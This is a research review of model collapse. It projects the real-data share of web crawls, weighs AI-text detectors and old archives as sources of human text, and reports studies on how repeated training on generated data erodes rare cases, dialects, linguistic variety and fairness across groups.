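The figures from Visokay and colleagues allow a rough projection of the real share of a pool that keeps growing. It rests on these assumptions:

- At the end of 2022, the pool holds ten yearly snapshots of equal size, all of them real.
- Each later year adds one snapshot of the same size. Common Crawl's snapshots have in fact stayed between about 1.1 and 2.1 billion usable pages since 2019.
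- Generated text makes up 4 per cent of the 2023 snapshot, 9 per cent in 2024, 15 per cent in 2025 and 23 per cent in 2026, then gains 8 percentage points a year.
- Developers keep repeated pages, and their filters accept human and generated text equally often.

The table gives the real share of three possible pools.

| Year | Newest snapshot only | Snapshots since 2023 | All snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
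| 2023 | 96% | 96% | over 99% |
| 2026 | 77% | 87% | 96% |
| 2028 | 61% | 80% | 92% |
| 2030 | 45% | 72% | 88% |

By 2030, most of the newest snapshot would be generated, but a developer who kept every snapshot would still have a pool that is 88 per cent real. The real share falls to 78 per cent if the filters accept generated text twice as often as human text. It falls to about 75 per cent if the developer instead removes duplicates across snapshots and this cuts the older ones to a tenth of their size. The assumed growth rate may be too high for the later years, because the generated share of a snapshot can stay above half only if more than half of new pages are generated.

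Many of the real pages in a new snapshot are old pages that the crawler has collected again, so they aren't fresh data. The inflow of fresh real data depends on new pages, and between half and two thirds of those still seem to be written by humans. If that continues, the pool easily meets Turgeman and Tirer's condition for errors to disappear eventually, although it is close to the point where their rate of improvement starts to slow.

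Accumulation with fresh real data fits this evidence best of the simple regimes, and replacement fits it badly. The training budget may or may not grow as fast as the data. The fifth assumption also holds so far, since the real share is falling but the measurements don't suggest that it is approaching zero.

### What detection can achieve

Developers could use a detector to remove generated text before training. Visokay and colleagues estimate that one detector, Open Pangram, catches about 73 per cent of fully generated English text and wrongly flags 4.5 per cent of human-written English pages. If a developer removed every flagged page, the generated share of English pages would fall from 33 to about 12 per cent. By the regression theorem in *Strong Model Collapse*, this would cut the error floor to about a seventh of its previous value.

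The same detector caught only 36 per cent of generated text in languages other than English, and it wrongly flagged 28.5 per cent of human-written pages that mix English with another language. Removing every flagged page would discard a lot of human writing, and it would mostly hurt languages that have less text to begin with.

Old detectors also keep missing the output of new models. He and Govindan's method, which uses the open detector Binoculars, missed at most about 3 per cent of the sites they built with commercial website tools in 2025. In September 2026, after one of those tools had changed, they built 67 new sites and the method missed all of them. It also missed every test site they generated with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.

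Pangram's commercial detector did much better, correctly classifying all 1,320 pages in their test, half written by humans and half from the new sites. But the test cost about $100, and at that price, checking the roughly 1.6 billion usable pages in one Common Crawl snapshot would cost about $120 million, compared with about $300,000 for Binoculars. A large company would surely negotiate a lower price or train its own detector, so the cost matters most to universities and small developers.

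*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring whole batches of documents instead. The score combines the variety of the vocabulary, the frequency of rare word sequences, and how much three small language models' estimates of the text's predictability differ. These estimates usually differ more for human text. The score compares each batch with text known to predate generative models.

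Myakala and colleagues also tested whether removing suspicious text helps. They mixed statements of eight invented facts into a small corpus that was 70 per cent synthetic, removed the highest-scoring batches first, and fine-tuned a small model on the rest. With model-generated contamination, the model recalled seven of the eight facts when they removed nothing, so there was little damage to repair. It recalled five after they removed three quarters of the batches, because by then they were deleting statements of the facts. The experiment is tiny, and they acknowledge that it leaves open whether removal can repair real damage, but it does illustrate the harm of removing too much.

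Even a detector that made few mistakes on single pages would not measure how varied a collection is. A thousand generated articles could each pass for human work and still be less varied than a thousand human ones, so a score for whole collections seems worth developing, even if this one is still far from practical use.

### Old text and records of origin

The date a page was crawled can be better evidence of whether a person wrote it than the output of an AI-text detector. Any page in a Common Crawl snapshot from 2019 was written by 2019, whatever date its owner puts on it now. Visokay and colleagues treat the 30 snapshots from January 2019 to December 2021 as practically free of generated text. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading companies already hold such data, so nobody needs to make a special effort to set it aside.

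Developers who buy and scan books printed before 2020 can similarly be confident that no chatbot wrote them. Some open collections, such as *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), with 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, also document their sources.

Old text would suit the final stage of the two-stage training that Li and Zou studied, in which a model is trained on its cleanest data last. It also gives detectors a baseline of human writing. But an archive contains nothing about events after it was closed. A developer who used it as the only source of real data would have accumulation without fresh real data.

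New text needs some other record of its origin. Dolezal and colleagues favour cryptographic records of human authorship, similar to C2PA, a technical standard for documenting where a file came from. They consider watermarks, hidden signals in a model's output, too easy to get around. But authorship records would help only if many writers and publishers adopted them, and a signature can show who published a text more easily than whether a model drafted it.

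The supply of fresh human text also depends on access. Common Crawl can't reach pages behind logins or on sites that block crawlers, which excludes much of social media. If publishers with human writers block crawlers more often than sites with generated text do, human-written text will shrink faster as a share of what developers can reach than as a share of the whole web. Licences with those publishers could make up some of the difference.

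### Many models feeding one another

Most experiments on collapse follow a single line of models, each trained on its predecessor's output. Synthetic text on the web comes from many models, and Dolezal and colleagues consider it an open question whether training on such a mixture causes the same damage.

Having many models reduces random errors only slightly when they all train on data from the same pool. Suppose ten developers each draw their own sample from the pool, and each contributes a tenth of the next synthetic batch. In the bell curve example, this lowers the ceiling on each model's error from 2.93 to 2.67, because all ten models inherit the errors already in the pool and each still trains on a limited sample. The benefit is larger when developers have different real data, as in the earlier regression example, where output from an independent model reduced the error by a quarter.

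Systematic errors could partly cancel if they differed between models. For example, if five models overestimate people's height and five underestimate it, their average output is about right. But if all ten overestimate it, adding more models doesn't help.

Evidence from the web suggests that models share many habits. Dolezal and colleagues found that generated and AI-assisted pages were 33 per cent more similar in meaning to one another than human-written pages were, even though website owners presumably used a variety of models. Bestvater and colleagues found that dashes were about twice as frequent in pages from 2026 as in pages from 2023, and the construction "it's not just X, it's Y" was nearly three times as frequent. People may have picked up some of these habits from reading chatbot output, but the shared direction of the changes makes it doubtful that the models' errors cancel out.

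Dolezal and colleagues found that the range of meanings narrowed as generated text spread, which also complicates the assumption that data is getting better. They found no significant rise in factual errors or loss of variety in writing style, so each page may be perfectly good on its own.

Models also influence one another by filtering training data. Meta used Llama 2 to help build the quality classifiers for Llama 3's training data, and Hugging Face then used Llama 3 to select pages for FineWeb-Edu. Anyone who trains on that dataset is training on text that one model rated highly, even if people wrote every page. If several developers rely on the same classifier, their training data will lack the same kinds of text, and mixing their models' output later won't restore it.

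### What better models do and don't show

Frontier models have kept improving while generated text spread across the web, which is good evidence against the fear that contamination would soon make new models useless. It is much weaker evidence about what happens at higher synthetic shares because, according to the projection, a pool that includes the old snapshots would still be about 96 per cent real in 2026. Developers also add synthetic data on purpose, but they select it, and it can help for reasons that don't apply to unlabelled web text.

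Improvement also doesn't show that contamination is harmless, because companies have increased computing power, filtered more carefully and changed how they train models after pretraining. Dolezal and colleagues expect contamination to leave this later training largely unaffected, since it mostly uses newly generated data or feedback from tasks. A model could therefore be much better than its predecessor but worse than it would have been with cleaner pretraining data, and overall scores would not reveal the difference.

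Scale might make contamination less important, but the evidence for this is indirect. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) projects that with enough computing power, up to about 10³⁰ operations, models would learn more from unfiltered web text than from filtered text. Its data dates from before 2023 and probably contains little generated text. The study shows that large models can learn from messy human writing, which may be quite different from learning from generated text that lacks rare content.

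In a more direct test in 2024, Hugging Face trained two models with 1.8 billion parameters on each of the 96 snapshots, using 27 billion tokens and the same basic filtering each time. Phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry", had become much more common in the latest snapshots. Yet models trained on those snapshots did well, and Hugging Face concluded that the synthetic text at least didn't seem to do drastic harm. This is better evidence than the success of commercial models because model size and training method stayed the same.

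But Hugging Face's test came early, when generated text was still a small share of the web. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it made up only about 7 per cent of .com pages in February and March 2024. The test was also small, since each model was trained on less than a five-hundredth of the data used to train Llama 3. In *A Tale of Tails*, synthetic data caused harm only with larger training sets, and Hugging Face cautioned that its own result might not hold for much larger training runs.

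## What happens to rare cases and minority groups

A model's average loss can hold steady or even improve while the model gets much worse at some rare cases. Shumailov and colleagues argue that models first lose the tail of the data distribution, where rare cases lie. Schaeffer and colleagues, who defend accumulation, also expect some of the tail to disappear. Researchers know less about how much of it survives when old data stays in the training set, because most experiments on rare cases replace the old data.

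### What an average hides

Suppose a dialect makes up 0.1 per cent of the test text, and a model has a loss of 1.82 on all text, like the small GPT-2 model trained on children's stories. If the loss on the dialect doubles, the average loss rises by 0.1 per cent, to 1.8218. Perplexity on the dialect rises from about 6 to about 38, while overall perplexity rises from 6.17 to 6.18.

In that experiment, accumulation lowered the average loss to 1.74 by the fourth round. If the loss on such a dialect had doubled, the average would have been 1.742, which would still have looked like a clear improvement. Accuracy can hide failures on rare cases in the same way. If one scan in 10,000 shows a certain disease, a program that never recognises the disease can still be right 99.99 per cent of the time.

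Real dialects can make up much less than 0.1 per cent of training data. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched 12 mostly English training datasets for African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Its share of documents ranged from 0.18 per cent in the least filtered dataset to 0.0009 per cent in FineWeb-Edu. At FineWeb-Edu's share, doubling the loss on the dialect would raise the average loss by less than one part in 100,000.

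These shares come from an automatic classifier that makes many mistakes. In one dataset, native speakers recognised features of the dialect in only about four in ten of the texts that the classifier had rated at least 50 per cent likely to be written in it. Many of the others were lists of search terms or the names of rappers.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest giving each sequence of models a "model collapse profile" that reports the different kinds of damage separately. A random test set measures rare cases poorly, since 10,000 documents would include only about ten in a dialect that makes up 0.1 per cent of the data. Developers therefore need a separate test set for each rare group, which they can build only for groups they have thought of.

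### Three ways to lose the tail

A finite sample can miss a rare item by chance, as in the counting model. Accumulation corrects this because the original examples stay in the pool. Random errors are also as likely to raise an item's share as to lower it, so its expected share stays the same.

Decoding, the way a program picks tokens from a model's probabilities, does more lasting damage. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales them to add up to 1. If a common word has a probability of 99 per cent and a dialect word has 1 per cent, a temperature of 0.7 cuts the dialect word's probability to 0.14 per cent. A program that draws only from the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 90 per cent, would never choose it. Xie and Hu list such settings among the reasons models get worse at rare names and subjects early on.

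A quality filter can also reject unusual text because it looks like bad text. This can happen to human-written text before the first model is trained.

The table compares how these causes affect a rare kind of document. Each figure is the expected share of such documents in the tenth model's training data, as a percentage of their share in the real data, assuming that nothing else goes wrong.

| Cause of the loss | Replacement | Accumulation |
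|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 100% on average, but often zero for the rarest kinds | 100% on average, and never zero |
| Each model generates the kind half as often as it occurs in its training data | 0.2% | 35% |
| A filter accepts the kind half as often as other text, before round 1 only | 50% | 50% |

Accumulation greatly slows the loss from decoding, but the share would still fall to 11 per cent by round 100. It can't undo the filtering, because the rejected documents never enter the pool.

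The difference between random sampling and biased decoding also matters for social bias. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto studied models whose outputs become later training data. They found that the growth of bias depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training distribution. Suppose 80 per cent of the nurses in a dataset are women. When nothing else indicates a nurse's gender, a model that samples at random will write "she" about 80 per cent of the time, while one that always picks the likelier word will write "she" every time. Male nurses would then disappear from the generated data after one round.

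### How filters treat minority text

C4, a widely used web dataset, excludes every page that contains a word from a block list. Deas and colleagues compared C4 with and without this filter. By their counts, it removed about 8 per cent of all documents but 37 per cent of those a classifier identified as African American Language.

The block list also changed how often different features of the dialect appeared. Leaving out "is", as in "he at home", was the most frequently detected feature before filtering but was much less common afterwards. Deas and colleagues suggest that such changes could affect speakers differently depending on their region and class.

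Filtering for educational value had an even larger effect. The dialect's share fell from about 0.03 per cent in FineWeb to 0.0009 per cent in its subset FineWeb-Edu, so a document in the dialect was about a thirtieth as likely as the average document to pass the filter. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automatic filters, and most were more likely to keep mainstream white English than the dialect, especially in song lyrics and social media posts.

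These preferences matter because filters remove most of the web. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* reports that reproducing the rules behind RefinedWeb, another web dataset, leaves only 13 per cent of the text. Large models can also learn from unfiltered text, so developers with enough computing power might be able to keep more of the unusual text with little loss in average performance.

There is also evidence for strict filtering. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that German models did better after several passes through a small, high-quality dataset than after one pass through a larger, less filtered one. They were still improving after seven passes. But the evaluation used general benchmarks and instruction-following tests, which are a poor guide to how well a model handles Bavarian or Low German. Standard German also has far more text than most languages, so more of it can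 be discarded.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) recommends using filters to remove bad data at scale, and warns that small high-quality datasets lack diversity. This seems sensible for common kinds of text, but it doesn't protect dialects that the filter misclassifies as noise.

### Words, grammar and small languages

Several experiments measured the loss of linguistic variety directly. Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) tested replacement in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*. They fine-tuned OPT-350m, a 350-million-parameter model, on three writing tasks. In each of the next five rounds, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the previous model's output.

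The table gives their scores for variety in wording (the percentage of three-word sequences that are distinct), sentence structure and meaning. Higher scores mean more variety.

| Measure | Task | People | First model | Sixth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | News summaries | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
| Wording | Scientific abstracts | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
| Wording | Stories | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
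| Sentence structure | News summaries | 3.17 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| Sentence structure | Scientific abstracts | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| Sentence structure | Stories | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
| Meaning | News summaries | 46.6 | 47.2 | 46.6 |
| Meaning | Scientific abstracts | 40.4 | 39.4 | 37.1 |
| Meaning | Stories | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

Wording and sentence structure mostly became less varied, while the range of meanings hardly changed. Guo, Shang and colleagues conclude that variety fell most in story writing, the most creative task. Their figures for sentence structure support this, but their figures for wording do not. Between the first and sixth models, wording lost 13 per cent of its variety in stories, compared with 28 per cent in news summaries and 39 per cent in abstracts.

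The decoding settings may explain the difference. The researchers sampled stories fairly freely, at a temperature of 0.7, but used 0.5 for abstracts and 0.3 for news summaries. For the summaries, they also limited each choice to the most likely tokens that together held 10 per cent of the probability, which usually left only one token. This makes comparisons between the tasks unreliable, but the decline within each task is clear.

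The researchers also tried two changes to the story task. In one, they scored the synthetic stories with a model that judges whether sentences are linguistically acceptable and discarded the lowest-scoring fifth, which made variety fall faster. In the other, about a fifth of each training set consisted of human stories that no earlier model had seen, which helped only slightly.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) examined which parts of a language disappear first. They compared model collapse with experiments in which people learn an artificial language from one another in a chain, and the language gets simpler and more regular. They ran ten rounds of replacement on two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral. Each round produced 50,000 passages for fine-tuning a fresh copy of the same base model.

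The researchers tracked 50 grammatical constructions, such as simple sentences with an object and rhetorical questions. By round 10, the rarest quarter retained 32 per cent of their original variety, compared with 88 per cent for the most common quarter. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, survived for 4.2 rounds on average, while purely structural ones lasted 8.7.

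Irregular English verb forms became 43 per cent less common. "Wrung" had turned into "wringed" by round 3, but "went" was still in use at round 10. German and Turkish also became more regular.

Guo, Wu and Yiu consider this order of loss partly distinctive of cultural transmission. The counting model also predicts that rare items disappear first, so the frequency pattern alone is weak evidence for their explanation. The earlier loss of context-dependent constructions is stronger evidence, although these might also be harder for a model to use correctly.

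One measure, how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar structures, improved from 0.41 to 0.47 by round 3, then fell to 0.31 by round 10. Irregular verb forms had already declined by 11 per cent by round 3, so a developer who stopped there might have seen the improvement and missed this decline.

Filtering slowed the damage when it tested whether a passage communicated something. Guo, Wu and Yiu had a larger model check whether each passage could be used to answer questions, was consistent and kept its meaning when summarised, and they kept the best 70 per cent. Irregular forms declined by only 15 per cent, and the measure of structure was still 0.48 in round 10. Keeping a random 70 per cent did not improve that measure.

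The acceptability filter in the story experiment had the opposite effect, probably because it favoured typical sentences. The two studies used different models and measures, so the comparison is indirect. Still, it suggests that developers should check what a filter rejects before assuming that filtering for quality preserves variety.

Small languages are at risk for similar reasons. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that languages with little text are already in the tail, where models have higher perplexity. In an experiment that used 5,000 generated samples per language, apparently in place of real ones, these languages shifted the most. The paper calls the result preliminary.

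Multilingual models could make this better or worse. They can apply what they learn from languages with a lot of text to languages with little, which makes up for some of the missing text. But a model trained on far more English than Quechua might write Quechua with English patterns, and later models trained on its output would learn those patterns as if they were normal Quechua. The paper leaves open how collapse works in multilingual models and how it affects communities whose speakers often switch between languages.

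### Groups of people in the data

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, studied how repeated training affects groups of people. In their main experiments, they replaced the data in every round. Each new image generator learned from the previous generator's pictures, and each new classifier learned from generated pictures labeled by the previous classifier.

In an experiment with CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the group treated as the minority eventually made up 0 per cent of the generated images. The groups were men and women, neither of which is rare in CelebA, so replacement can eliminate even a large group. But this is poor evidence that groups disappear while average performance holds steady, because the generated faces had become useless for training classifiers within five rounds.

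It is also hard to predict which group will disappear. With FairFace, a face dataset with a roughly even mix of races, image quality fell badly but the mix of groups stayed balanced. In a set of handwritten digits where two colours stood in for groups, the images converged on something like an 8, but both colours remained common.

Recycling only the labels can also do damage. When Wyllie and colleagues kept the same image generator but trained each classifier on labels from the previous one, accuracy on the coloured digits fell by 10 to 15 percentage points over 40 rounds. On FairFace, accuracy fell from 57 per cent to chance within ten rounds, and the accuracy gap between groups grew by about ten points.

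A developer who tested each classifier against its predecessor's labels would have missed this, because the classifiers that learned only from recycled labels were nearly 100 per cent accurate and almost perfectly fair on that test. Old test labels from people are therefore worth keeping, even if the training data changes. In another version, half the training data in each round was real, which greatly slowed the decline.

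Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, found growing gender bias in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. They trained it on 27,752 biographies of people in 28 professions, then replaced these with generated biographies for five rounds. Each round started from the same model in one version and from the latest model in another.

In the bias test, the model identifies people's professions from real biographies. The bias score is the squared difference between its accuracy for men and for women, averaged across professions. The table also includes scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would score about 25.

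| Model | Bias score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on biographies | 10.3 | 44.4 |
| After training on human biographies | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| Same starting model each round, round 1 | 17.5 | 42.2 |
| Same starting model each round, round 5 | 17.9 | 39.1 |
| Continued training, round 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 |
| Continued training, other generation method, round 5 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

Most of these synthetic biographies began with 30 tokens from a human-written one. For the last row, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three human-written examples. The model in that row had a low bias score, but it had also lost nearly all its general knowledge and was worse at identifying professions, so the score isn't evidence of fairness.

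Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias rises before standard measures show serious damage. They cite falling perplexity, but they measured it on each round's own training data. Generated text is easier to predict than human writing, so the fall doesn't show that the model still predicted human writing well. With continued training, the MMLU score also dropped a lot as bias rose.

The first round with the same starting model is better evidence. The bias score rose by a third while the MMLU score stayed the same. The bias score then fell to 14.2 in round 3 and rose again to 18.3 in round 4, so some of the first rise could be noise.

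The changes within individual professions resemble the loss of a distribution's tail. With continued training, the model got relatively worse at recognising male nurses and female professors. Men and women are both common in the data overall, but either can be rare within a profession, so a developer who checks only the total numbers of men and women would miss the problem.

### Strong and weak skills under accumulation

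None of these experiments on language and groups kept all the old data, but Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) did in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on real exercises and the synthetic ones from every round so far, then compared its skills with the original model's.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the fine-tuned model improved at questions about data and money, where it was already strong, but got worse at algebra and scheduling, where it was weak. The paper reports similar patterns on other tests and calls this a "polarization of competence".

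Average accuracy hardly reflected the change. The original model solved 78.3 per cent of the GSM8K problems. After five rounds of accumulation, models trained on exercises generated in two ordinary ways scored 79.2 and 78.0 per cent. A developer looking at those figures would have concluded that the synthetic data did little harm.

The skill scores are less certain than the averages. Luo and colleagues had a language model tag each problem with the skills it requires. They calculated the scores with a method from educational testing, which assumed that a model with all the required skills answers correctly 90 per cent of the time and a model without them 10 per cent. Experts did not check the tags, and Luo and colleagues describe the scores as a guide for generating exercises, not exact measurements.

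This is still the most direct evidence that accumulation can hide a loss in language models. The autoencoders that stopped generating glasses, even though the old photographs stayed in the pool, are a similar case for images. But a weak skill isn't necessarily rare in the data, so the result may reflect the skill's difficulty more than the loss of rare cases. The result also comes from fine-tuning, and nobody has published a comparable test for large models trained from scratch on accumulated data.

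### Variety can disappear without repeated training

Some variety is lost the first time a model generates text, before any model trains on synthetic data. In the experiment by Guo, Shang and colleagues, the variety of wording in stories fell by 32 points from the human level by the sixth model. The first model, which was trained only on human stories, accounted for 26 of those points. For news summaries, the first model accounted for 13 of 32 points. Keeping old training data would not have prevented this initial loss.

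Training on people's preferences can reduce variety further. Schaeffer and colleagues write that a collapse in diversity is "happening now". They cite a study by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He in which essays people wrote with help from a version of GPT-3 trained on human preferences were more alike than essays written without help. The original GPT-3 had no such effect. They also cite Sonia Murthy and colleagues, who found less variety in preference-trained models than in versions trained only to follow instructions.

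The formula for repeated choice also covers a single training run if 1/β takes the place of the number of rounds, where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose a model uses two phrasings equally often, and people prefer the first one 60 per cent of the time. If the rewards match people's choices, the second phrasing ends up with this share:

1 / (1 + 1.5^(1/β))

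With β = 1, the second phrasing keeps a 40 per cent share, which matches people's preferences. With β = 0.1, a common setting, its share falls to 1.7 per cent. Training usually stops before the share falls that far, so the loss should be smaller in practice.

Preference training could also make a dialect rarer in a model's output if most of the people giving feedback prefer standard English. Even a slight preference could be enough, and the model's average reward would go up. Low variety in a new model's output is therefore not enough to show that it trained on too much synthetic data. To find the cause, researchers would have to compare models before and after preference training, sampling from them in the same way.

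### Rare facts and small communities

Rare facts and small communities can both be in the tail of the training data, but losing them causes different harms. A model that loses information about a rare disease may give a patient the wrong diagnosis, while one that loses a dialect may misinterpret its speakers or imitate them in a way they find insulting. A group can also be large in society but rare in the training data, as speakers of African American Language are.

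A developer can often supply a missing fact from a good source. For example, a program can look up a disease in a medical database, and an expert can check whether generated examples describe it correctly. Rephrasing one accurate article in several ways may also help a model learn the fact. But many imitations of one speaker don't represent a community, because they leave out the variation between its members.

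Text from a community is also harder to verify. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American Language to rate texts from C4. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the raters' agreement was 0.75 on whether a text had features of the dialect. It was only 0.19 on whether a model should write such a text, and about zero on whether the text was stereotypical. A single score from one verifier would hide these disagreements.

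Keeping every rare text isn't always a good solution either. Deas and colleagues estimate that more than a quarter of the C4 texts in the dialect may be inappropriate for a model to generate and may reinforce harmful stereotypes. Some of the texts came from companies' social media accounts. Adding native speakers' everyday conversations would probably help more than loosening filters alone, provided the speakers agree to their use and have a say in how developers select them.

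The two problems can overlap. A skin disease may be common overall but appear mostly on pale skin in medical photographs. A model could then recognise the disease well on average but poorly on dark skin. An expert could verify new pictures of the disease, but developers would also need pictures of patients with dark skin.

### Filling gaps with synthetic data

Developers can use synthetic data to add rare cases on purpose. *Beyond Privacy* (2023), a survey of synthetic data, argues that a suitably constrained generator can produce fair data even if it learned from unfair real data. For example, it could produce equal numbers of biographies of male and female nurses. This could weaken the link between gender and profession, but the new biographies of male nurses would be only as varied and accurate as what the generator has learned about them.

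Wyllie and colleagues tested a form of balancing in their image experiments. For each training batch, they drew somewhat more examples than they needed, then chose among them to make the groups as equal as possible. On three of the four datasets this usually reduced unfairness, especially when only the labels were recycled.

The limit on extra examples made a big difference. Suppose a batch has 100 places and the method may draw 125 examples. If a group makes up 10 per cent of the examples drawn, only about 12 or 13 will come from that group, far fewer than the 50 that would fill half the batch. Drawing more would help only if the generator can produce examples of the group.

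On FairFace, balancing didn't improve fairness when the labels were recycled, because the first generator had produced too few faces of most racial groups. Wyllie and colleagues also warn that reusing the same few generated examples can expose a small group to more labelling errors and faster collapse, so extra synthetic examples could harm the group they were meant to help.

Luo and colleagues targeted weak skills rather than groups. Their method, KITE, finds the skills behind a model's wrong answers and has the model write new exercises for them. It raises the probability of unlikely tokens to make the exercises more varied. Each round, it keeps 500 of 2,000 exercises, choosing those on which the model's plausible answers disagree moderately, since these are probably neither too easy nor too hard.

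After five rounds of accumulation with KITE, which aims synthetic data at a model's weak skills, Llama-3-8B solved 81.1 per cent of the GSM8K problems, compared with 80.0 per cent after training on the human exercises alone. Without that focus, it solved 76.2 per cent, fewer than before any fine-tuning. Aiming synthetic data at a model's weaknesses can therefore work better than adding more of it.

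The gains were smaller on harder tests, and on one set of graduate-level science questions they could have been due to chance. KITE also used a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, to check the answers, so part of the information came from outside the loop. The other synthetic methods had the same help and did worse, which suggests that the choice of exercises mattered too. But Luo and colleagues did not measure individual skills again after using KITE, so the higher average doesn't show that the weak skills recovered.
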